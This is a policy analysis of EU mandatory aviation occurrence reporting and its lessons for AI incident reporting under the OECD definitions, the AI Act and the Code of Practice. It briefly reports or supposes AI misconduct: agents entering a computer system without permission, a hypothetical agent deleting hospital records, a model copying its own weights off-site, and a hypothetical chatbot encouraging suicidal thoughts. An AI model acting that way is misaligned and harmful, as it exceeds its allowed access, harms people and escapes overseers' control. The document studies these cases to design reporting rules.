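Scores let minor events stay in the database without distracting people from serious ones. But the totals depend heavily on the tenfold steps, since a single X1 counts as much as a hundred X3s. The regulation does not explain how its drafters chose those steps or the weights of the barriers. A ranking based on them is a reasonable guide to where to look, but it does not measure how many people are likely to die.

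### Reports the list does not require

Article 5 of Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation organisations, member states and EASA to run voluntary reporting systems for events the list leaves out. The 2003 directive had left such systems optional, according to SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014*.

People can even use this channel to report a hazard before it has led to any event. For example, a pilot might report a taxiway sign that is easy to misread. Such hazards would be hard to cover with a list of reportable events.

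The airline must send the authority every mandatory report. It applies the general test of harm to voluntary reports and need only send those that may involve an actual or potential safety risk, though a member state can require it to send them all. EASA expects airlines and authorities to discuss what counts as a risk, so that one airline does not pass on what another discards. The authority treats mandatory and voluntary reports the same way once it receives them.

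The voluntary channel is meant to catch dangers that the drafters of the list did not foresee, but the airline filtering the reports may not recognise those dangers either. As partial safeguards, an airline must analyse all the reports it collects, including those it does not forward, and staff who do not trust their employer's system can report directly to the authority.

### What the airline has to do next

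Under Article 13, airlines and other organisations must analyse their reports for hazards, individually and in groups. If they find something that needs correcting, they must act in good time and check whether the action worked.

If the analysis of a reportable event reveals an actual or potential risk, the organisation must send the authority any preliminary results and its planned action within 30 days of the original report. The final results should follow within three months. EASA allows more time for complex cases, because a rushed analysis could miss the cause. The authority can also ask for the analysis of events the organisation considered harmless and require further action if the response is inadequate.

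For example, if the airline found that the same warning light as in the Stockholm case had come on in other aircraft, it might replace the sensor across its fleet or change how technicians inspect it. The captain who filed the report did not need to know about the other cases.

Organisations must also tell their staff what they have done in response to reports. According to the law's preamble, this is because people are more willing to report if they can see that reports lead to action. At least once a year, member states publish a safety review with anonymous totals, trends and the action they have taken. Reports from across the EU also go into a shared database, the European Central Repository, where authorities in one country can find events from another.

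### Protecting people who report

Many items on the list require people to report their own mistakes. A captain must file a report after missing an assigned altitude, losing track of the situation or continuing an approach that broke the airline's rules. A captain who expects to be disciplined for a mistake may decide not to report it.

The EU applies a principle called just culture. Under the definition in Regulation 376/2014, nobody should punish staff for actions or decisions that fit their level of training and experience. The principle does not protect anyone who is grossly negligent, breaks the rules on purpose or sets out to cause damage.

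Article 15 limits what anyone may do with the reports. Authorities and employers may not use them to assign blame or liability, or for any purpose other than safety. EASA understands this to rule out giving them to the press or, in general, to the courts. Article 16 adds protection for the person who reports and for anyone named in the report:

- Employers may not penalise them because of what the report contains.
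- Member states may not start proceedings over unintentional breaches of the law that they know about only from the report.
- If disciplinary or administrative proceedings do take place under national law, nobody may use the report against them.
- National authorities and EASA may not record names or other personal details in their databases.

These protections have two exceptions. The first is wilful misconduct. The second applies when a person showed a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility that caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. An ordinary error, even a bad one, should not meet this test. A pilot who set the wrong altitude while tired and distracted would probably keep the protection, but one who flew drunk would lose it.

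The protection for reporters has other gaps. National criminal law takes precedence, so a prosecutor may be able to open a case where the regulation would otherwise prevent one. The ban on state proceedings does not stop an injured passenger from suing. In a formal safety investigation, a court or other competent authority can order the release of a report if it decides that the benefits outweigh the damage to future investigations. EASA also accepts that an authority may suspend a licence or require more training if safety requires it. These measures are not meant as punishment, although a pilot who loses income because of them may see them that way.

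The analysts who score the reports also worry about how their decisions will look in hindsight if they rate an event as low risk and a similar one later kills people. Under the preamble, member states should therefore not prosecute authority staff over decisions that were reasonable given the information available at the time, though this protection is also subject to national criminal law. It matters more in a system where analysts judge events instead of captains, because the analysts also become responsible for misjudging them.

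A wide list depends on this protection more than a narrow one does. The authorities will usually hear about a crash even if the captain doesn't report it, because of the wreckage and witnesses. They may never hear about a misread display unless the person who misread it tells them. Member states must set penalties for breaking the rules, which can include failing to report, but a penalty does little to deter silence if nobody else knows about the event, so the protection has to make it safe to report.

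### What an AI list would need

An AI reporting list could divide the work in the same way. A company would report that its AI agent had entered a computer system without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and an authority would then judge how dangerous that was. To do this, the authority would need an agreed set of worst outcomes, knowledge of the barriers against them, and staff able to score events.

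Aviation analysts choose from ten types of accident and can estimate the possible deaths largely from the size of the aircraft. There is no such obvious measure for an intrusion by an AI agent. The worst likely result could range from a leak of test data to the shutdown of a hospital, depending on what the system it entered controls and what the agent was trying to do. An authority could perhaps use the number of people who rely on that system as a rough equivalent of aircraft size. It would also have to compare deaths with stolen data, financial loss and violations of rights, whereas the aviation scheme deals mainly with deaths, injuries and damage to aircraft.

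Possible barriers include the model's training, the isolation of its test environment, software that monitors its actions, a person who must approve certain steps, and the defences of the system it tries to enter. Putting them in order and weighting them is much harder than naming them. Adding their weights, as the European scheme does, could also exaggerate how much protection remained, because one failure could remove two barriers. For example, an agent that escapes from an isolated environment may also escape the monitoring software that runs there.

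The staff would need detailed records of what the agent did and the skill to interpret them. Companies could make the first assessment, as airlines do, but the authority would have to be able to challenge it.

An AI law could take effect before all of this is in place. The EU's list of aviation events took effect in November 2015, more than seven years before authorities had to use the common scoring scheme. In the meantime, organisations classified risks by their own methods. AI companies could do the same at first, but until they shared a scale, an authority would find it hard to tell whether one company's "low risk" meant the same as another's.

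## What a decade of list-based reporting in Europe shows

The EU's binding list of reportable aviation events has applied since November 2015. By 2019, authorities were collecting far more reports than before, but it is less clear whether the extra reports made flying safer. For most of the decade, the list barely covered drones and cyberattacks.

### How the European Commission evaluated the rules

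The main evidence is the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), which covers 2015 to 2019 and draws on a study by the consultancy Ramboll. Ramboll used an interrupted time series, which estimates the regulation's effect as the difference between the actual figures and a forecast of what would have happened without it. The forecast extended the trends of 2009 to 2015 and allowed for other influences, such as growing air traffic.

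Ramboll also collected opinions through 39 interviews, three workshops (two with national authorities and one with industry) and an online survey that 99 people answered at least in part. The Commission's own public consultation received 198 responses.

The forecast has no control group, such as a set of similar countries where the rules stayed the same, so anything else that changed reporting around 2015 would look like an effect of the regulation. Besides listing events, the regulation required voluntary reporting systems, protected people who report, standardised the contents of reports and extended the rules to organisations that the 2003 directive had left out. Other EU rules already required many companies to run safety management systems, which include reporting. Even if the regulation caused the whole rise in reports, nobody can tell from this design how much of it came from listing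 the events.

The survey was skewed towards those who receive reports. National aviation authorities, which receive them, supplied 34 of the 99 respondents, and no airport operator answered. Ramboll analysed the groups separately where it could, which reduces the bias but doesn't make up for the lack of responses from airport operators.

### More reports, but of what?

The European Central Repository, the EU's shared database, received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, a rise of about 45%. Its total contents grew from 1,125,264 reports to 2,548,578 over the same period. Traffic growth alone probably does not explain this increase. Passenger numbers rose by 26% between 2014 and 2018, and Ramboll's forecast, which accounted for traffic, was well below the number of reports filed.

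The growth was less steady than it looks from the two annual figures. To reach the 2019 total, the repository must have gained an average of about 310,000 reports a year from 2016 to 2018, more than in 2019 itself. Either reporting peaked early or some countries were also uploading older reports.

The number of reports can also exceed the number of events, because several people may have to report the same collision. The European Commission found that some countries did not match up duplicate reports before sending them to the repository. Part of the increase could therefore come from more people reporting each event.

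A bigger obstacle to judging the list itself is that most member states store mandatory and voluntary reports together without marking which is which, preferring to encourage companies to send everything. The European Commission accepted in *On the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020), its report to the European Parliament and the Council, that this made it hard to tell how far people were meeting their legal duty. Without those labels, nobody knows how many of the additional reports concerned events on the list either.

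The reports became about 10% more complete. Ramboll measured this by checking how often people filled in each mandatory field, such as the date or aircraft type. More complete reports are easier to sort and compare, but a completed field can still contain a mistake.

The most direct evidence about the list comes from the public consultation, where a majority of respondents agreed that it had clarified which events people must report. This is only the opinion of people who chose to respond, but many of them have to use the list at work.

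Opinions were more divided on whether the reports covered everything important. Of 71 survey respondents, 45 thought that the reports captured all occurrences that endangered or could endanger safety, and 41 thought that they gave a complete and clear picture of the risks. Authorities were generally satisfied with that picture, although they accepted that some events probably went unreported. Companies and their associations were more doubtful. They may be better placed to judge, because an authority sees only the reports it receives, while an airline's staff also know about events that colleagues decided not to report.

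The Commission attributed some of this uncertainty to the difficulty of judging whether an event poses a significant risk. The list was supposed to spare people that judgement, but many of its items still include conditions about harm, and the voluntary channel has no list.

### Did accidents fall because of the reports?

Ramboll's analysis put the accident rate at 3.5 per million flights before the regulation and 1.3 afterwards. However, the rate had been falling since 2014, before the regulation applied, and accidents are so rare that a few more or fewer can change the rate noticeably. New aircraft, better training and other safety rules could all have contributed to the decline.

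Figures for less severe events are even harder to interpret. The rate of serious incidents peaked in 2016, but the Commission attributed this to changes in how officials classified events, not to more dangerous flying. A country that introduces a new reporting trigger should expect the same problem, since its statistics will change even if the number of dangerous events stays the same.

The European Commission wrote that "no firm conclusions can be drawn" about whether the regulation had reduced accidents, but in the same paragraph it said the regulation had contributed to the fall in accidents "to some extent". In its public summary, *Aviation safety* (2021), the Commission went further and stated that the regulation had contributed to the overall improvement of aviation safety. The first statement fits the evidence best. More reports plausibly help people find hazards sooner, but the evaluation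 does not trace a fall in accidents to particular reports and the repairs or new procedures that followed.

### What the reporting cost

The European Commission estimated that the regulation cost the aviation industry about €15.3 million in 2018. That is a little over €50 per report, based on the number of reports in 2019. National authorities' costs rose from about €2 million in 2014 to almost €8 million in 2019, and each country needed about three more full-time staff on average. EASA spent an extra €700,000 a year.

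The industry figure is little more than a guess. Only three companies returned the questionnaire on costs, and they were a ground handler, a maintenance company and a manufacturer, not airlines. Ramboll filled the gaps with assumptions and scaled up the results using the number of reports and the size of each market. The figure still gives a useful sense of scale, because even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be less than the price of one new long-haul airliner.

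The estimate of the benefits is less reliable. The Commission valued them at about €66.5 million for 2015 to 2019 and reported a ratio of benefits to costs of 1.14. It concluded that the benefits "clearly outweigh" the costs, which overstates a 14% margin. More importantly, much of the estimated benefit depends on a possible reduction in accidents and serious incidents, and the Commission could not establish that the regulation had caused any such reduction.

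### Collecting reports instead of analysing them

Reports help prevent accidents only if someone analyses them and acts on the findings. National authorities told the Commission that the regulation was unbalanced, with detailed requirements for collecting, processing and storing reports but much vaguer ones for analysing them. Staff spent so much time on collection, processing and storage that they had little left for analysis. They also did most of the quality checks by hand.

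According to Ramboll's study, the workload and the lack of a clear definition of "analysis" led member states to take only a limited number of corrective and preventive actions. Fewer than half of the participants at the industry workshop had taken such actions because of an analysis, although almost all used analyses in other ways, such as to train staff.

In its 2020 report, the European Commission credited the regulation with a significant part in improving analysis across the EU, but in its evaluation three months later it found no improvement in analysis and follow-up. The most likely explanation is that the system developed differently at EU and national level. Experts from EASA and the member states pool their data in the Network of Analysts, which helps to set priorities for the whole EU, while many national authorities lacked the staff, money or skills to do much with their own reports.

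The regulation also left unclear who should check that companies followed it. Member states can divide the handling of reports among up to three authorities without making any of them explicitly responsible for overseeing the whole regulation. The European Commission called this the regulation's main deficiency.

The list may even have weakened voluntary reporting, which was meant to cover what the list leaves out. Participants in the consultations described a lack of voluntary reports about hazards and unlisted events. They said this was mainly because nobody was sure what counted as "other safety-related information" and because companies were using their limited resources to meet mandatory reporting requirements. Each new item on the list brings in reports of a known problem, but it may therefore leave staff with less time to describe an unfamiliar one.

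Authorities had trouble because the EU expanded the collection of reports before most countries had the means to use them. A shorter list might not have solved the problem if each report had still required many fields and manual checks.

### Why people might stop reporting

The feedback that encourages people to report was often missing. At the industry workshop, 23 of 25 representatives thought it was not very clear, or not clear at all, what authorities did with reports. Some companies described the repository as a "black hole". Many also thought the deadlines of 72 hours for a report and 30 days for a first analysis were too tight.

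Legal protection for reporters was also incomplete. Each member state must appoint a body to enforce the just-culture rules, which protect people who report honest mistakes. The Commission found that 11 states had not done so properly and opened legal proceedings against them. Where a body did exist, it did little to reassure people who had not heard of it, and only 4 of 31 participants in the industry workshop knew of one in their country.

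The regulation encourages aviation authorities to agree in advance with judges and prosecutors on how reports may be used, but only seven states had any such arrangement. Rules about names also cannot guarantee anonymity in small companies, because colleagues may be able to tell who filed a report from the details of the event.

The Commission found that authorities had used the data in the repository only to improve safety, although staff sometimes entered personal details by mistake. Companies and other interested parties made only 86 requests for information from the start of the regulation to the end of 2019, and the authorities refused six.

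### Drones and cyberattacks

Both of the main gaps in the list concerned technology that was changing quickly. The clearer gap was drones, which a 2018 law had already brought within the reporting regulation. For simpler drones, whose design needs neither a certificate nor a declaration, the regulation applied only if someone died or was seriously injured, or if the event involved a crewed aircraft. It covered more events for more advanced drones, but operators still did not know which ones they had to report. The Commission concluded that the list might need updating.

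Suppose an advanced drone loses contact with its pilot while crossing a town, then flies home automatically. This could have endangered people below, so it could well meet the general definition of an occurrence. But the list had no section for drones, and its sections on flying were written for aircraft with a pilot on board. The operator would have had to decide whether an item meant for an airliner or a light aeroplane applied to the drone.

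The list covered cybersecurity only indirectly. Air traffic controllers could report a cyberattack as a failure in the security of an air traffic management system, and airport staff could report it as a security event at an aerodrome. The main regulation also mentioned "security-related occurrences" in the operation of aircraft. These categories covered some attacks, but somebody who found malware in a maintenance computer might not have thought to use any of them.

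The European Commission took more than five years to update the list, although it had been confident that it could do so "in a timely and efficient manner". Europalov's *Etterforsking og forebygging av flyulykker* (2026), a page on a Norwegian website that tracks EU law, dates the draft amendment to 4 May 2026. The Commission accepted comments until 1 June and adopted the amendment as Implementing Regulation 2026/1821 on 27 July. Nearly all of the delay came before this formal process, which took 12 weeks.

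The preamble justifies acting in 2026 on the grounds that there was by then enough experience with drones to identify the significant risks. Waiting was sensible, since an earlier list might have named the wrong events. But reports are an important source of such experience, and people are less likely to file them if they don't know what to report. Delaying the list may therefore also delay the evidence needed to write it.

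### What the new drone list contains

The amendment adds a sixth annex, for drones. It covers only drones whose design needs a certificate or declaration under EU law, because the Commission considers their operations riskier. These drones tend to be more capable, fly in more complex surroundings or share airspace with crewed aircraft. Operators of simpler drones, such as hobbyists, do not have to report the events on this list.

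Unmanned Airspace's *European Union updates incident mandatory reporting mechanism, extending drones and U-space coverage* (2026) reproduces the items in English. Some come straight from the older list, such as "Any rejected take-off". Others describe problems specific to drones, such as a failure to broadcast the drone's identity or "Unauthorised UAS [unmanned aircraft system] operation over assemblies of people". Another group covers U-space, the zones where drones may fly only with the support of digital traffic services, and includes a drone leaving such a zone without permission.

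Comparing this annex with the updated list for airline captains, in the European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1821 de la Comisión* (2026), the Spanish version of the law, shows how the drafters adjusted the same events to a different kind of aircraft:

| Event | Airline captains must report it | Higher-risk drone operations |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected take-off | Always | Always |
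| Collision with wildlife | Always | Only if it endangered the drone |
| Wake turbulence (disturbed air behind another aircraft) | Always | Only if it endangered, or could have endangered, an aircraft or person |
| Faulty or lost control link | Not applicable | Only if it endangered, or could have endangered, an aircraft or person |
| Failure of the system that keeps a drone inside its permitted area | Not applicable | Always |

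The drone annex relies more on judgement than the original list for airline captains. A potential-harm condition appears in 17 of the annex's 78 items, compared with 9 of the 73 in the captains' list. The drafters may have been less sure which drone faults matter, or they may have wanted to limit the number of reports about machines with nobody on board. An event that appears in the annex is not always reportable. The operator whose drone lost contact over a town can now find an item about the control link, but must still decide whether anyone could have been in danger.

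Other items on the list have no condition. A drone that leaves its authorised area is reportable even if it flies over empty fields, and so is a fault in the system meant to keep it there. The drafters treated the loss of a safety limit as important whether or not anybody was nearby.

The older parts of the list needed much less revision. The annex for airline captains grew from 73 items to 75, with one new item on meeting a drone in U-space and another on information security. Among the wording changes, the item on low fuel now refers to fuel or energy so that it covers batteries. After 11 years, the original items still work well for describing events such as rejected take-offs, bird strikes and missed assigned altitudes.

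### Why the cybersecurity item is so general

The drafters covered information security with one broad item, which they repeated in most parts of the list. Papageorgiou (2026), in *EU occurrence reporting rules now include information security*, a post on EASA's website, quotes it as "Abnormal behaviour of a system due to an information security incident". The examples are compromised data, malware and distributed denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system with traffic. The item applies to airline and light aircraft pilots, maintenance staff, controllers, airports, ground handlers and operators of higher-risk drones, but the sections for gliders and balloons omit it.

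The preamble, as Europalov reproduces it, describes the item as "broad and generic", meant to catch these events "without prescriptive detail". Malware, stolen data and a failed security update can disrupt a system in very different ways, and a list of attack methods would have been long and would soon have missed new ones. The drafters instead named the result that matters for safety, a system that stops behaving normally. So, as Papageorgiou points out, not every cybersecurity event is reportable. An airline need not report a fraudulent email that an employee deletes, but it should report malware that makes a flight-planning system produce wrong figures.

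The item is harder to apply than "any rejected take-off" because it requires a diagnosis. A pilot can see that a display is behaving strangely but may not know whether the cause is malware, a software bug or a loose cable. Papageorgiou advises companies to coordinate their operational, safety and information security staff, so that whoever notices a symptom can learn its cause from a colleague who understands it. Without that cooperation, an event could go unreported even though two departments each knew part of what had happened.

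It is also unclear whether the item covers deliberate attacks. The preamble focuses on accidental events and gives deliberate attacks on critical systems as an example of events that may fall outside the item. But the item itself includes denial-of-service attacks, which are deliberate, as an example, and its wording makes no exception for deliberate acts. The safest reading is therefore that abnormal behaviour matters more than motive.

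### Why some security events leave the list

The amendment also removes bomb threats, hijackings, security events at airports and failures to match bags with passengers from the list at the end of 2027. From 1 January 2028, people will report them under a separate aviation security system, which the European Union created in February 2026 through Regulation 2026/247. In aviation, "security" means protection against deliberate acts such as sabotage, while "safety" mainly concerns accidents. The Commission judged that security authorities were better placed to deal with these events. It kept the old items on the list until the new duty begins so that there is no gap in reporting.

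Some events will stay in both the safety and security reporting systems. Pointing a laser at a cockpit is a safety problem because it can blind a pilot, and it may also be a crime. The same person may have to report it twice because the regulation allows safety reports to be used only to improve safety, which, according to the preamble, means they can't be passed to security authorities. Those authorities also need the information quickly. The duplication is a nuisance, but it results from the protection that encourages people to report their own mistakes.

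### Covered in principle, but not named

The EU's general definition of an occurrence already covered the new risks, because it applies whether the danger comes from a bird, a drone or malware. But people lacked a clear statement of which drone and cybersecurity events to report. In this respect the experience favours listing specific events, because a definition can cover an event without prompting anyone to report it.

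Some drone operators may instead have recognised an event as dangerous but not reported it because, on EASA's reading of the law, people have no duty to report unlisted events. The European experience is therefore weak evidence about a general test that is binding in its own right. The 2003 directive had such a test, but its uneven results could also have had other causes, such as differences in national penalties.

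There is also no evidence yet that naming the new events works. The amendment took effect on 17 August 2026, and the evaluation's figures end in 2019. If reports about drones rise sharply over the next few years, authorities will have to separate the effect of the new annex from the growth in drone flights. This would be easier if they recorded which reports were mandatory and which annex item each one came under.

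## Definitions of AI incidents by harm

The EU waited to add drones to its list of reportable aviation events until it had enough experience to know which drone events mattered. Governments had little comparable experience when they began to write rules for AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU both based their definitions on the harm AI might do, without specifying what a system would have to do to cause it.

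### The OECD's four kinds of harm

The OECD is a group of 38 countries that develops common policies and standards. It drafted its definitions so that governments could describe AI failures in the same terms. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

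- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A serious AI incident has a more severe result of the same kind, such as a death or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure. An AI hazard is anything that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

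The definitions are specific about harm but leave the event almost entirely open. "Development, use or malfunction" covers nearly everything people do with an AI system, including misuse. An incident can happen before a system is released, for example if a company infringes copyright by training a model on somebody else's material. The notes to the definitions also broaden the harms, so that health includes mental health, harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation, and violations of rights include hate speech and disinformation.

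The definition of an ordinary AI incident sets no minimum severity, so one false and damaging statement about one person could count. This definition suits the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects media reports, but it would be a very broad trigger for mandatory reporting. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide which incidents and hazards its own rules should cover.

In February 2025, the OECD followed the definitions with a common reporting framework, which has 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. Like ICAO's standard headings for aviation reports, the framework makes reports easier to compare but does not specify which events people must report.

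### Risks that have not become incidents

The OECD counts near misses as hazards. Wei and Heim separate the two and divide the path to harm into four stages. A hazard is a condition of the system itself, and it becomes a situation when the system is exposed to an outside environment. The situation can then lead to a near miss or a harm event. Wei and Heim call the underlying conditions "issues" and use "incidents" only for near misses and harm events.

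Suppose a company's AI agent tends to ignore limits on which computers it may use. That tendency is a hazard, and connecting the agent to the internet creates a situation. If the agent tries to log in to a hospital's system and fails, that is a near miss. If it gets in and deletes patient records, that is a harm event. A rule that requires reports only after actual harm applies only at the last stage, although the company could have fixed the problem at the first.

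The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, ran into this difficulty in practice. They accept any "alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated", which is wider than a test of actual harm. Even so, within two years they had a backlog of reports that failed the test, as McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, explain. They give three examples:

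- China had developed an AI "prosecutor" to press charges, but no harm had happened yet.
- An article warned that deepfakes threatened online relationships, but it had no specific case.
- Researchers had shown that small changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software, but nobody had exploited this.

The most troubling omission is a known weakness that could make a self-driving car miss a stop sign. Aircraft designers in the EU must report similar unsafe conditions even if no crash has occurred.

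The editors responded by adding a second category, "issue", for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". The word "detected" matters because an AI system may already have harmed people without anyone noticing. According to McGregor and colleagues, the choice between the two categories usually depends on whether someone alleges that an event meets the stricter test, which nobody can do for a harm that hasn't been noticed.

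### The AI Act's definition of a serious incident

The EU turned a similar definition into law. Article 3(49) of the AI Act has three parts, and all of them must be present.

The first is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". The meaning of "malfunctioning" is fairly clear, but the Act does not define "incident" separately, so its definition of a serious incident is partly circular. Including "incident" presumably extends the definition to systems that worked as designed and still did harm.

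The second part requires that the incident or malfunction "directly or indirectly" lead to the harm. For example, software could cause harm indirectly by misreading a medical scan, leading a doctor to give the wrong treatment. The Act sets no limit on how many human decisions may come between the system and the harm.

The third part is the harm itself, and the threshold differs between the four kinds. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious. A disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so a day-long power cut might not qualify under that heading if engineers later restored everything. The definition sets no such threshold for infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. If it is read literally, one unlawful rejection of a job applicant could be a serious incident, whereas the OECD requires a serious violation or breach.

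According to DLA Piper (2025), businesses have criticised many of the definition's terms as confusing when they try to build reporting procedures around them.

### Who must report, and how quickly

Article 73 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*) places the reporting duty on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, who report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. A provider is usually the company that developed the system. High-risk systems include those for hiring and credit scoring, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

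A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act also sets a final deadline, normally 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the serious incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries.

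The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

An airline captain's 72-hour reporting period usually starts with an event in the cockpit, whereas an AI provider may first have to learn of harm that occurred on a customer's premises to a person it has never dealt with.

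### Whether the duty applies yet

As of December 2026, the duty in Article 73 has almost no practical effect because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The Omnibus did not change the start date of Article 73, which is in a different chapter and formally applied from 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates. However, the reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's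 central bank, therefore give the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting too. This reading is more workable because a provider cannot easily owe a duty that depends on a classification not yet in force.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 might therefore never have to report serious incidents involving it, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

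The European Commission's guidance on the duty is also unfinished. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation that ran from 26 September to 7 November 2025. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus had passed, and no final version appears to have been published by December.

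### The draft guidance as an informal list

Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the Act's term "serious incident" as abstract and credits the draft guidance with making it concrete. The Commission did this partly with examples, which companies may treat as a list of reportable events.

According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, an incident or malfunction of an AI system may include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. These resemble the entries on an aviation list, and an engineer could recognise most of them without knowing whether anyone was hurt. But none is reportable by itself. If software that prioritises emergency patients stops working for an hour and nurses take over safely, the provider does not have to report the malfunction.

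Another set of definitions narrows the harms that count. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the draft counts infringements of fundamental rights only if they interfere with those rights significantly and on a large scale. Its examples are discriminatory recruitment, discriminatory credit scoring and biometric systems that misidentify people. The draft adds a threshold that the Act's wording lacks, so a single unlawful rejection would probably no longer qualify as a serious incident.

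The examples make it easier to recognise a reportable case. Like the annex of the 2003 aviation directive, and unlike the EU's current aviation list, they illustrate a general test. A provider therefore cannot decide whether to report a case just by checking whether it resembles an example. When France and Germany each decided how to use the 2003 annex, their totals differed thirtyfold. National authorities could diverge similarly over AI, although they will share one directly binding definition.

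### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

A separate duty already applies to companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55(1)(c), which requires these companies to document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the power to fine them took effect a year later under the amended *Article 113*.

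"Without undue delay" is not a number of days. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, fills the gap with deadlines for an initial report:

| What the system or model led to | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
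| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

Most of the Code's categories repeat the harms in the Act, but a cybersecurity breach is a type of event. This category includes cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and cases where a model copies its own weights to an outside computer. A company could recognise these events before anyone suffers a loss.

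The breach still has to be "serious", but the Code does not define that word in measurable terms. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but a cybersecurity breach is not among the four harms in its definition of a serious incident. A signatory that follows the Code as written would report a serious breach within five days, while a company that has not signed could argue that the Act requires a report only if the breach led to one of those harms.

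The Code does more than the Act to help companies find out about harm. Signatories agree to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents to them. The Commission has also published a reporting template for these models. According to the law firm act legal, filing a report does not amount to admitting wrongdoing. This is much weaker than the protection for pilots, because it does not stop an authority from using the report in an investigation.

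### The case for starting from harm

One argument for harm-based definitions is that they cover what the public wants to know. If an AI system contributes to a death, the victim's family and the voters who demanded regulation are unlikely to care whether the cause was a drop in accuracy or an unexpected behaviour. The Commission lists accountability and public trust among the aims of Article 73, and a law that did not require a death to be reported because nobody had foreseen the technical fault would serve neither aim.

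Harm-based definitions also apply to any technology. The OECD's definition uses the same words to cover a hiring tool, a medical device and a group of interacting agents. Perset and Aranda drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, and found that incident definitions commonly focus on actual harm, potential harm or both. Companies that already report data breaches or faulty medical devices will therefore recognise the approach.

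The strongest argument for defining incidents by harm may be that drafters do not need to predict how AI will fail. Wei and Heim expect new abilities to appear after release and cause types of incident that nobody anticipated. They chose an effects-based definition for their own research because it captures most events of interest, though they do not suggest that regulators could apply it as it stands. The EU's long delay over drones shows what can happen when a list of reportable events must be updated to cover a new technology.

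The approach fits less well with another of the Commission's aims, detecting risks early. A report of one death can help prevent a second, but when reporting requires actual harm, nothing has to be reported before the first. The approach also works only if someone notices the harm and connects it to the AI system, which is much easier in some cases than in others.

### Three test cases

#### A biased hiring tool

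Suppose employers use a tool that puts 30% of applicants from one ethnic group through to interview, but only 24% of equally qualified applicants from another. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, so they cannot tell whether the tool was biased. An employer with 50 applicants from each group would see 15 from the first and 12 from the second go through. If the tool were fair, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

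The provider could combine results from many employers. With 5,000 applicants from each group, 1,500 from one and 1,200 from the other would go through, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. To show that the tool caused it, an analyst would still have to rule out differences in qualifications, perhaps by submitting applications that differ only in the name.

However, the provider may not know the applicants' ethnicity. The Omnibus lets providers and employers process such sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for bias once the postponed rules apply, but the new provision expressly "does not create any obligation" for employers to look for it. The harm could continue for years until a researcher, an equality body or a lawsuit reveals it.

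The OECD's phrase "series of events" fits this kind of harm, and discriminatory recruitment is one of the Commission's examples. But if only large-scale infringements count, somebody has to do the combined analysis before anyone can know that there is a duty to report. It is also unclear whether the deadline would start with the first suspicious statistic or only after the analyst had ruled out other explanations. If the tool had affected applicants in several countries, the provider might then have only two days to report the harm, even though finding it had taken years.

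#### A chatbot conversation before a suicide

Suppose a user describes suicidal thoughts to a chatbot over several weeks, the chatbot appears to encourage them, and the user dies. The company has the conversation but may not know about the death, because it sees only that the user has stopped logging in. The family may not find the conversation for months, if ever. A coroner, journalist or lawyer could be the first to know about both.

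Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports from more kinds of people when knowledge is spread out like this. They cite a study of an emergency department in which staff identified most new incidents, but patients and their families helped find others. A similar approach for chatbots could let families and coroners report directly to an authority.

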